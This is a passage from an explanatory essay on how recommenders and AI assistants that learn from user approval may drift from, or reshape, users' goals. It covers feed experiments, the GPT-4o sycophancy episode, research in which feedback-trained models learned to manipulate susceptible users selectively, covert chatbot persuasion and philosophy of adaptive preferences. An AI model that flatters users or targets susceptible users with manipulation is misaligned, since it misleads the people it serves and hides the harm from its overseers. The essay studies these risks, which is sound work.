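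The counting rule in Ana's assistant can't plan like this because it uses only her past acceptances, so any change it causes in her is accidental. An assistant trained to maximise her acceptances over a whole year could get more of them by making her easier to please, perhaps by getting her out of the habit of comparing prices. Whether it could succeed depends on how easily people change, which researchers have to assume in their simulations.

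### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta ran a set of large experiments on real users. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users from the usual ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023).

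The change led people to spend much less time on the platforms and to see more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber idea more directly with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they gave a lower ranking to content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. This content made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of the eight attitudes chosen in advance, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed measurably. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12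 standard deviations or more in either direction, a shift that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

In the same experiment, people engaged with like-minded content less in total, because they saw less of it, but they became *more* likely to engage with each like-minded post they did see. An assistant reading a log of this behavior would infer a loss of interest if it counted engagements, but a gain if it divided them by exposure. The like-minded posts people still saw may have been the most appealing ones, so this doesn't prove that scarcity made people keener. Still, it goes against the assumption that people respond less to what they see less often. That assumption made thrift vanish under the corrected rule when Ana's habits followed her exposure.

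These experiments gave people who had used a feed for years a different one for three months, so they do not show what the original feed had done to them. The break from the algorithm was also incomplete. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also use recommendation algorithms. Most of their friends were still using ranked feeds and posting things they had found there.

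The experiment also changed only a small part of anyone's political information. It cut like-minded sources by a third, but political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test the effects of turning the algorithm on and off because X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had been using before, and 4,965 people completed the study. They could then compare people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to stay, separately for the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who began on the ranked one.

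| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (standard deviations) | Effect of switching it off (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| All views on policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first column, every effect except the last is statistically significant. None in the second column is significant at the usual 5% level.

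The accounts people followed are part of the explanation. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did. Among people who switched it on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people exposed to the algorithm. Someone who followed an account the algorithm had introduced would keep seeing its posts after switching the algorithm off.

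This would explain why switching off the algorithm did nothing, and possibly why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no change in attitudes. But people who start on a chronological feed have actively chosen it, so they may respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other observable differences, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

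The findings on X and Facebook also conflict less than they first appear to. Neither platform's experiment found an effect on hostility between parties. The X experiment did change views about current issues, but by 0.12 standard deviations, which is right at the edge of what the like-minded-sources experiment could rule out for its own measures. Gauthier and colleagues mention a separate experiment on X that did affect hostility between parties. It used a browser extension to move posts expressing that hostility, or anti-democratic attitudes, up or down the feed. They also note that studies of YouTube's and Google's algorithms have found little evidence of filter bubbles. The answer seems to depend on what an algorithm promotes and which attitude the researchers measure.

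Policy priorities are the closest of these outcomes to goal weights. Participants ranked areas such as inflation, immigration and crime by importance, and seven weeks of the algorithm changed the ranking a little. Their survey answers may not match what they would endorse after careful thought. Even so, this is good evidence that users changed, and it comes from ordinary use of a feed.

This is weaker evidence for the feedback loop in Ana's story, because the ranked feed favoured conservative posts for Democrats and Republicans alike, so people's opinions didn't simply move further in the direction they already leaned. The closer parallel is with trying to undo the change. Suppose the assistant's maker discovers that thrift has lost weight unfairly and resets everyone to the weights they chose on the first day. By then Ana may have an annual subscription to the fast shop, her card saved there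 and no account anywhere cheaper, so her choices could stay much the same.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

Longer exposure to a better recommender might narrow what people consume. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, using 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it stood at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during the period. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

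They measured concentration by squaring each title's share of all plays and adding the squares. The total is 1 if everyone watches the same title and 0.1 if viewers divide their plays equally among ten. With the improved system, the concentration of recommendations fell by 5.7% and the concentration of plays by 1.2%. Plays moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. Subscribers also watched 1.2% more distinct titles, and the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%.

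So better recommendations spread viewing out, at least a little, and people relied on them more. The experiment compared them with a slightly older version of the same system, so it doesn't show how Netflix's viewers would differ if they had never had recommendations. The concentration figure also describes the whole audience. It could fall even if each viewer's range narrowed, for example if one came to watch only cookery shows and another only crime dramas. The rise in distinct titles per person is some evidence against such narrowing, but a person can watch more titles without watching more genres.

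The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed. The total number of positive ratings was 0.57% higher, but viewers gave one to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. Aridor and colleagues think this is because people started some titles they would otherwise have skipped.

Their explanation for the pattern is useful for thinking about neglected goals. When a recommender has little information about a title, it recommends the hits instead. Better algorithms need less data to predict who would like a moderately popular film, so those films gain. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because so few people watch those titles that even a good algorithm has too little data. A goal that Ana acts on three times a year gives an assistant similarly little data. A better algorithm might help the assistant serve her second-favourite cuisine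 long before it helped with thrift.

### Habit without a change of mind

Accepting something can also make a person more likely to accept it again. For example, Ana's monthly acceptance rate for the fast shop's offers might be 40% plus 0.3 times the previous month's rate. If she starts at 40%, her rate rises to 52%, then 56%, and settles at 57%. The extra 17 points come from habit, not from any change in how she values speed and money.

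An observer who saw only the rise couldn't tell whether it came from habit, a change in her goals, or a temptation she keeps giving in to. Two experiments would help. One is to pay her to avoid the fast shop for a month and then stop paying. If habit matters, her acceptance rate will still be lower the following month (40% instead of 57% in this example). The other is to let her set a limit on next month's fast orders. If she sets a strict limit and orders less as a result, that suggests a self-control problem.

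In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) temporarily paid people to use social media less and let people limit their own future screen time. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, so it was partly habitual. The limits also reduced use substantially. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. They also found that people gave too little thought to how today's use would affect tomorrow's.

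This is the closest measured case of the loop in Ana's story, in which accepting something now makes accepting it later more likely. It also shows why that loop needn't involve a change in values. People who adopt a limit on their own scrolling evidently still want to scroll less, even after years of scrolling more. If an assistant took their growing use as a growing preference, that would be record drift. But habit could still weaken a goal eventually if people come to like what they do, as Franklin and colleagues argue.

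### Weeks and years

The mathematical models of drift often run for thousands of rounds, while the field experiments last two or three months. A null result after three months is compatible with several different futures. Suppose that a feed moves some attitude by about 0.06 standard deviations in twelve weeks, which is half of what the experiment on like-minded sources could rule out. Here are three invented paths that all pass through roughly that point:

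| How the effect develops | 12 weeks | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off quickly | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Grows by 0.005 a week | 0.06 | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Widens an initial lean of 0.5 by 1% a week | 0.06 | 0.34 | 6.1 |

Three months of data could hardly separate these paths, and most studies would report no effect for all three. After five years, the shift on the first path would still be negligible, and the second would have moved an average person to about the 90th percentile. The third would have moved them six standard deviations, beyond practically everyone in the country. That is absurd, so something must stop that kind of growth, whether boredom, friends who disagree or other sources of information.

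The null results are therefore consistent with slow drift, but they aren't evidence for it. If feeds changed attitudes quickly and strongly, these experiments would probably have detected it. Anyone who thinks the effect is slow needs separate evidence, because a null result from a study of any length can be explained by saying the study was too short.

The clearest reason to take it seriously anyway is that most participants had already used these platforms for years, so any effect that levels off may have done so before the research began. An experiment on existing users would then find nothing, however large the original effect had been. The results from X fit this explanation, since switching the algorithm on affected people who had been avoiding it, while switching it off had no effect on people who were used to it. In a summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen also suggests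 that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side of the Meta project. In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, they say that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes, and that nobody knows why. The period may have been too short, the platforms may have been around for too long already, or people may get information from too many other places.

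That last possibility may apply less to an assistant. A Facebook user also hears about politics from television, colleagues and family. If Ana has one assistant do all her shopping, she may have no other regular way to learn what cheap groceries cost. But she also gets a bank statement every month, which is a more regular check on her spending than most people get on their political opinions.

### What about thrift and privacy?

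These experiments measured political attitudes, viewing, clicks and time spent, not thrift or privacy, so they don't show whether an assistant that kept suggesting the fast shop would make Ana care less about money. Political attitudes may be a poor guide to that. They could be harder to shift than a private resolution to spend less, because people defend them in arguments and share them with friends. But they could also be easier to shift, because changing an opinion about a distant war costs no money, whereas giving up on thrift shows in the bank balance.

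Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who have never used a shopping assistant and randomly giving half of them one that learns from acceptances and the other half one that keeps the weights they chose at the start. Before the experiment, and then every few months for at least two years, someone other than the assistant's maker would show both groups their recent spending and data-sharing and ask what they endorse. Comparing those answers with the assistant's profile would reveal record drift, and comparing the two groups' answers would reveal user change. Everyone would then use the same neutral assistant for a month, to see whether any difference in behaviour outlasted the difference in suggestions.

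The study would need about 1,600 people in each group still answering at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is slightly smaller than the effect on X. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 6,300 per group. Keeping that many people in the study for two years would be expensive.

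## What happens when chat assistants and agents learn from approval?

Chat assistants are closer to Ana's case than feeds are, because people ask them for advice and let them act. They can learn from approval in two ways. A company can use all users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model they share. An assistant can also keep a memory of each user's approvals, corrections and habits. Other people's ratings can change how the shared model treats Ana even if she never rates anything, whereas the memory kept about her depends on her own behaviour.

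### Ratings that train everyone's model

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

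OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

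An example with invented weights shows how this can happen. Say an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the agreeable signals carry a share $\lambda$ of the total weight, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.9 - 0.4\lambda, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3\lambda$$

Training favours the honest answer until $\lambda$, the share of weight on agreeable signals, passes 3/7, or about 43%. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight to agreeable signals would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would move 45%, and training would start to favour flattery.

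OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. First, its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, looked good, but none of those it relied on for launch tracked sycophancy. Second, its A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. This was much the same evidence that the new reward signal used, so the test was poorly suited to reveal that the evidence was misleading. Checking Ana's profile against her acceptances would have the same flaw. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

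Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, but OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Several things changed at once, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The same diagnosis would apply to an assistant that learned from what Ana accepted on Wednesdays without asking about her Sundays.

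### Treating susceptible users differently

The GPT-4o update was easy to notice because so many people got it at once. A model that flattered only some of its users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

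This manipulation would barely change average approval. If it raised approval among 2% of users from 60% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.6 percentage points, which a company would probably read as a small improvement. The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how common it is in products. A model could learn to recognise when someone like Ana is tired and likely to approve of an indulgent suggestion, even if nobody has recorded that she is tired.

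### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen:

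- *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when users hand moral judgments over to the assistant, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive or whether they themselves are a good person, and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when users hand over actions that involve their values, such as asking for a break-up message and sending it word for word.
- *Reality distortion potential* arises when the assistant could mislead users about facts, for example by confirming that the government is following them.

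Language models rated each conversation's severity. For each type, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were rated severe. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe cases were much more frequent when people discussed personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one type at those levels, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

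On this account, Ana loses nothing by delegating her shopping to an assistant that buys what she would endorse. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who values a forest but is short of time, and so asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, their action has gone wrong even though their values are intact. Similarly, an assistant that keeps ordering from the fast shop while Ana still endorses thrift would be acting against her values without changing them.

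To find out whether users approved of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. They compared the thumbs-up rate for these conversations with the rate for all rated interactions.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value judgment | Above baseline | Below baseline |
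| Action | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |

Approval was lower once the harm to someone's judgments or actions had become visible, but this is partly because of how the classifiers identified harm. They often relied on signs of regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant had drafted, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Most people who had adopted a false belief showed no regret and still held the belief, which would explain why they kept approving.

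A system that learns from ratings gets little data about regret that comes later. People can approve of a message as soon as they read it, but they may regret sending it only after a reply arrives, and many won't go back to tell the assistant. In their main sample, Sharma and colleagues detected actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations and no actual value judgment distortion. They treat these figures as a likely lower bound because they could examine only one conversation at a time.

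The ratings don't prove that people prefer answers that could disempower them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and someone who wants decisive help may be grateful for any decisive answer. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may not be typical.

The same project tested a *preference model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies a reward during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts intended to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among its choices changed little as the sets grew. So the preference model was less biased towards these answers than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but training with it wouldn't reliably remove them.

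### When the newer preference counts as the right one

When an assistant stores a user's approval in its memory of that user, researchers usually assume that it should keep up with what the user wants now. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks a question when a request is unclear, acts, and updates its memory if the user corrects it. In the paper's example, a user called Kate likes Coke, then explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later switches to coffee. She corrects the agent each time it brings the wrong drink.

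They score the agent by counting its mistakes over $T$ rounds:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t, \qquad L_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \neq a_t^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action and $a_t^*$ is the best action given the user's current preferences. If those preferences switch at most $K$ times, an agent that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes at most about $K$ mistakes. An agent that never uses corrections makes a number of mistakes proportional to $T$, because it keeps bringing Coke.

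This standard is sensible for drinks. It is harder to apply to thrift, because the proof assumes a correction reveals what the user really prefers. When Ana overrides a cheap order on a Wednesday, the agent learns what she wants that day. In this system, a language model decides whether a correction contains anything worth storing, so her exact words could matter a great deal. "Get the fast one tonight" might pass as an exception, whereas "Actually, I'd rather use the fast shop" looks like a new preference. If the agent stores that preference and she never objects to a fast order afterwards, nothing in the system prompts the agent to reconsider.

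Preferences can also disappear without a correction. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of shopping, delivery and travel tasks for 56 invented users. Over the tasks, an average user gains 36 preferences, changes 5 and loses 7 or 8. Human annotators decide which preferences end, and a language model then writes conversations and orders to match. The model's instructions list reduced interest as one way to show that a preference has ended, alongside explicit rejection and other behaviour. One user, a teacher, loses the preference "Likes to buy practical items", which is about as close as the published example comes to thrift.

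Within the benchmark, reduced interest can reliably indicate the end of a preference because the designers ended the preference first. An assistant in use has to reason in the other direction, from the reduced interest to its cause. If its evaluators assume that a goal has ended whenever the user stops acting on it, they will score the assistant like this:

| What happened to Ana's thrift | The assistant drops it | The assistant keeps it |
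|---|---|---|
| She gave it up | Scored right, and is right | Scored wrong, and is wrong |
| She stopped acting on it but still endorses it | Scored right, but is wrong | Scored wrong, but is right |

Suppose 100 users stop showing signs of thrift, but only 30 have given it up as a goal. An assistant that drops thrift for all 100 is wrong about 70 of them, yet it scores 100% on a test that only rewards dropping goals. PersonaMem-v3's penalty for relying on expired interests has a similar weakness.

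A benchmark can test whether an agent respects unstated preferences if someone has recorded them. In one VitaBench task, a woman asks for a Cantonese dessert soup. She doesn't mention that she likes durian or that she orders only from shops rated 4.3 or higher, but the scoring rules include both. An agent that searched her past records recalled that she likes durian but ordered from a shop rated 4.0, so it failed. An agent that kept a written summary recalled the rating threshold and passed. The threshold counted in the scoring because an annotator had recorded it as still active. Someone who wanted to score Ana's thrift the same way would first have to know that her silence didn't mean she had given it up.

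Some systems at least preserve the old preference. *TRANSMEM* (2026) introduces a memory that records each change with the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. To reduce false alarms, it checks for a change only after several messages hint at one. With the larger of two models and the shorter of two sets of user histories, it answered 69.3% of questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for the next best system. The newer preference still supersedes the older one, and a language model fills in the reason. Ana's record might list "now values speed" as the reason when she had only been working late, but someone could later find the entry and ask her.

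### How much do assistants remember?

Many current systems struggle to follow a user's preferences, whereas the worry so far has been that an assistant might follow changes in Ana's behaviour too faithfully. The best model in VitaBench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50 out of 1 when it could read the user's full history. Its score fell to 0.45 when it relied on a memory it had written itself, and to 0.43 when it searched past records. It succeeded in all four attempts on only about a third of the tasks.

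Forgetting is only part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the correct preferences, the best family of models still averaged about 53%. The agents often chose popular or highly rated items instead of ones that suited the user. Stronger models also brought smaller gains on these tasks than they typically do in coding or mathematics.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, which tests whether assistants learn how a user wants to be helped, such as how much to explain and when to ask before acting. Four simulated users, modelled on television characters, each went through 99 sessions over four simulated months. They never stated their preferences as settings and only reacted to what the assistant did. The researchers then checked whether the assistant chose the right setting.

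| What the assistant had to go on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search past records | about 50% |
| A written summary that it reads in full | 59.2% |

Assistants that were told the correct preference chose it at least 96% of the time, so they struggled mainly to learn and find it. Even with the written summary, they chose correctly both before and after a preference changed in only 25.4% of cases.

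The systems that searched past records often stored the relevant information but failed to retrieve it. For example, one user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All three systems had the objection in memory, but none retrieved it when the assistant next had to decide whether to send something unprompted. Across a larger sample, a usable preference reached the assistant in only 7 of 334 cases with these systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the written summary.

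Thrift could get lost in the same way. These systems look for records that resemble the current request, and "order dinner" resembles Ana's previous dinners far more than it resembles what she said in January about her budget. If she has 100 stored dinner orders, five of them cheap, and the search returns ten roughly at random, it will miss all five cheap orders 58% of the time. Her habits would then dominate the decision even though the system never lowered a weight or deleted a goal.

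Li and colleagues also found that when contexts differed or preferences had changed, the model's wrong choices mostly matched what it would have chosen with no memory. So an assistant that stops considering Ana's goal of thrift may fall back on what suits an average user, regardless of what she has been accepting. This is still record drift, but correcting how the assistant counts acceptances wouldn't help. MemPABench doesn't directly test goals such as thrift, and four users is a small sample.

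Even accurate, relevant memories can make a model's answers worse. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected questions from benchmarks on the misuse of memory, keeping only those where the stored memories were accurate and relevant. Giving a model these memories cut its accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these moved towards the content of the memory. OpenAI similarly reported, in its account of the GPT-4o episode, that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally did so. If Ana asked which shop was better value, an assistant that remembered how often she used the fast one might favour it, even though the comparison should depend only on prices.

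### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test so far of whether a chatbot can quietly change the user, rather than just its picture of the user. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

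| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is small enough that it could be zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it.

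This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quickly talk people out of their views without their noticing. It also makes it less likely that a couple of months of convenient suggestions would make Ana stop endorsing thrift, since those suggestions contain no argument. *Just the Facts* (2026) also supports this. In its experiments on conspiracy beliefs, an AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying. Only an AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was clearly less effective. If persuasion depends mostly on facts and argument, a list of dinner options should have little effect on what someone believes.

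But slow drift differs from covert argument in ways that could make it stronger. The chatbot pushed people against their existing view, whereas an assistant that learns from acceptances offers Ana more of what she is already inclined to choose, so she has less to resist. The chatbot could also influence people only when the policy came up, while the assistant can affect Ana's thrift every time she shops. And the experiment measured opinions, but an assistant could strengthen a habit, or leave someone out of practice at comparing prices, without changing any opinion they would report.

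An assistant's record of a user's goals can drift without the user being persuaded of anything, so a study that finds no change in people's views doesn't show whether their assistants still represent them correctly.

Open conversation had a larger effect than covert influence, and it might matter more to a goal the user endorses. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But people who ask an assistant for advice start such conversations themselves. After a month of fast orders, Ana might ask whether it is silly to keep worrying about grocery prices. A model trained to win approval could agree that it is and give several good reasons, and she would probably rate the answer highly.

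## What is an adaptive preference, and when should it be distrusted?

Ana may really have stopped caring about money, but only after the assistant stopped showing her cheap options. An assistant that gave thrift no weight would then be describing her correctly, but something could still have gone wrong. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since the early 1980s. They disagree about whether a want that has shrunk to fit the available options is still a guide to what is good for the person, and those who distrust such wants disagree about why.

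### The fox and the grapes

A fox can't reach a bunch of grapes and concludes that they are sour. Jon Elster begins with this fable in "Sour grapes", his essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. Elster criticizes utilitarianism, which judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

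In Elster's account, an adaptive preference forms "behind my back", without the person deciding to have it. Wanting many things you can't have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the tension by changing what you want. He contrasts this with *character planning*, in which someone notices the same tension, understands it and deliberately tries to want different things, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The planner acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire.

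The results can differ too. The drive tends to overshoot, so people want less than they could get. It also usually makes people think less of what is out of reach, while a planner tries to see more good in what is available. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down or learn to appreciate his wife. In most cases, though, Elster thinks we can tell the two apart only by looking at how the want formed.

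An adaptive preference can also look like the result of learning. Suppose a farm worker is reluctant to move to the city, moves anyway and ends up preferring it. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster's test is whether he would prefer the farm again if he went back. He should if he had merely adapted, but not if he had learned something. The test is imperfect, since an addiction can also outlast the situation that produced it.

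Wishful thinking also differs from adaptive preference, because it distorts what people believe about their situation. Someone who misses a promotion may say that their superiors fear their ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference. The fox in the French version of the fable is therefore a doubtful example of adaptive preference, since he wrongly believes that the grapes are unripe.

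### Why contentment can mislead

Elster applies the idea to a question that historians argue about, whether the Industrial Revolution made British people better off. Suppose that it raised their standard of living but raised their wants faster. The figures here are invented, but they follow the pattern he describes:

| Total satisfaction, judged by | Life before industry | Early industrial life | Industrial life with wider benefits |
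|---|---|---|---|
| The wants people had before | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| The wants people had afterwards | 2 | 6 | 9 |

In a hypothetical case, people before industrialisation score 10 for satisfaction and can imagine nothing better. Afterwards they score 6 and wish they had more, but would hate to go back. A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings can't say which life is better, because people prefer the earlier life before industrialisation and the later life after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to regret the Industrial Revolution, because satisfaction fell from 10 to 6.

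Elster finds this unacceptable. He argues that freeing people from wants that had shrunk to fit their circumstances can be worth some frustration, and he compares the alternative to solving social problems with huge doses of tranquillisers. But why should the new wants count as any freer than the old ones? Elster accepts that the pursuit of material goods eventually turns into something like an addiction, but he denies that this had happened in the early stages of industrialisation. His argument against the opposite view, that it is "falsely sophisticated", is weak.

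In their introduction to the same book, Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. Someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have experienced too little of it to desire it. That person's weak desire for freedom is then poor evidence of how much it would be worth to them.

Martha Nussbaum's 2001 article *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of women's lot rather than a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. A researcher who measured her welfare in the early years by asking whether she had any complaint against her husband would have judged her life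 to be far better than it was. Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She would instead judge a society by a list of central capabilities, the things people need to be able to do and be.

A defender of preferences can reply that Vasanti never preferred to be beaten. She put up with it because she saw no acceptable way out, and she would have chosen a safe life if offered one. On this view, she was badly off because she lacked what she would have preferred. This is a good defence of the theory that people do well when they get what they would choose from a full set of options. But it doesn't help anyone who measures welfare by reported satisfaction or by choices from a short list, and an assistant has little other evidence to use.

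### Influence that has to stay hidden

Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they aren't autonomous, but he admits that he can't define an autonomous want and can only list ways in which a want may fail to be one. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, tries to supply the missing explanation. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. When a preference adapts to someone's options, *covert influence* is at work, meaning that the preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware.
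2. A preference is autonomous to the extent that the person has decided on it for themselves.
3. Covert influence reduces the extent to which people decide for themselves.
4. Adaptation therefore makes a preference less autonomous.

Everyone has preferences whose causes they don't know. Most people who love the food they grew up with have never asked why, and it would be odd to tell them to distrust that preference. The word "necessarily" in step 1 seems to exclude these cases, because someone can learn exactly why they like dumplings and go on liking them. The fox, however, could hardly go on despising the grapes after telling himself that he despises them because he can't reach them.

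Character planning is harder to account for, because a planner may use covert methods. Someone who has failed to get rid of a craving by open methods might ask an expert to use methods they won't notice. Colburn accepts that this can still be character planning, since the person openly decided to go through with it. The person must have chosen to be changed, but doesn't have to be able to follow how it happens.

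Colburn also notes a worry that the philosopher David Zimmerman raised about Elster's distinction. In *self-abnegation*, people whose options have shrunk dramatically consciously try to stop wanting what they have lost. This involves no covert influence, yet it looks much more troubling than a Stoic exercise. Colburn can reply that he treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for autonomy and leaves open whether it is sufficient. This reply is consistent, but it means a preference can pass his test and still deserve suspicion for some other reason.

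### Preferences that get in the way of flourishing

Serene Khader, who writes about poor and oppressed women in the global South, thinks it is a mistake to diagnose these women with a lack of autonomy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of that name, gives her definition. She calls a preference adaptive when:

1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
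2. the person formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing;
3. we believe that the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

The definition doesn't require a hidden drive, and a person with an adaptive preference may have reasoned well about the options they had. Khader thinks that development workers who see such people as lacking autonomy will treat their attitudes, rather than their deprivation, as the problem, and may encourage them to abandon their values.

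The reviewer replies that these are moral and practical considerations, which can't establish whether a preference is autonomous. It may be disrespectful to tell a woman that her preference isn't her own, and the statement may still be true. The reply seems right, but a development worker can apply the three conditions in Khader's definition without deciding whether a preference is autonomous.

Her definition does require someone to judge what flourishing is, and outsiders have a poor record of judging this for other people. Khader's answer is to start with a deliberately vague and minimal idea of flourishing and work out the rest in deliberation with the person concerned. She also describes three mistakes that an outsider should avoid:

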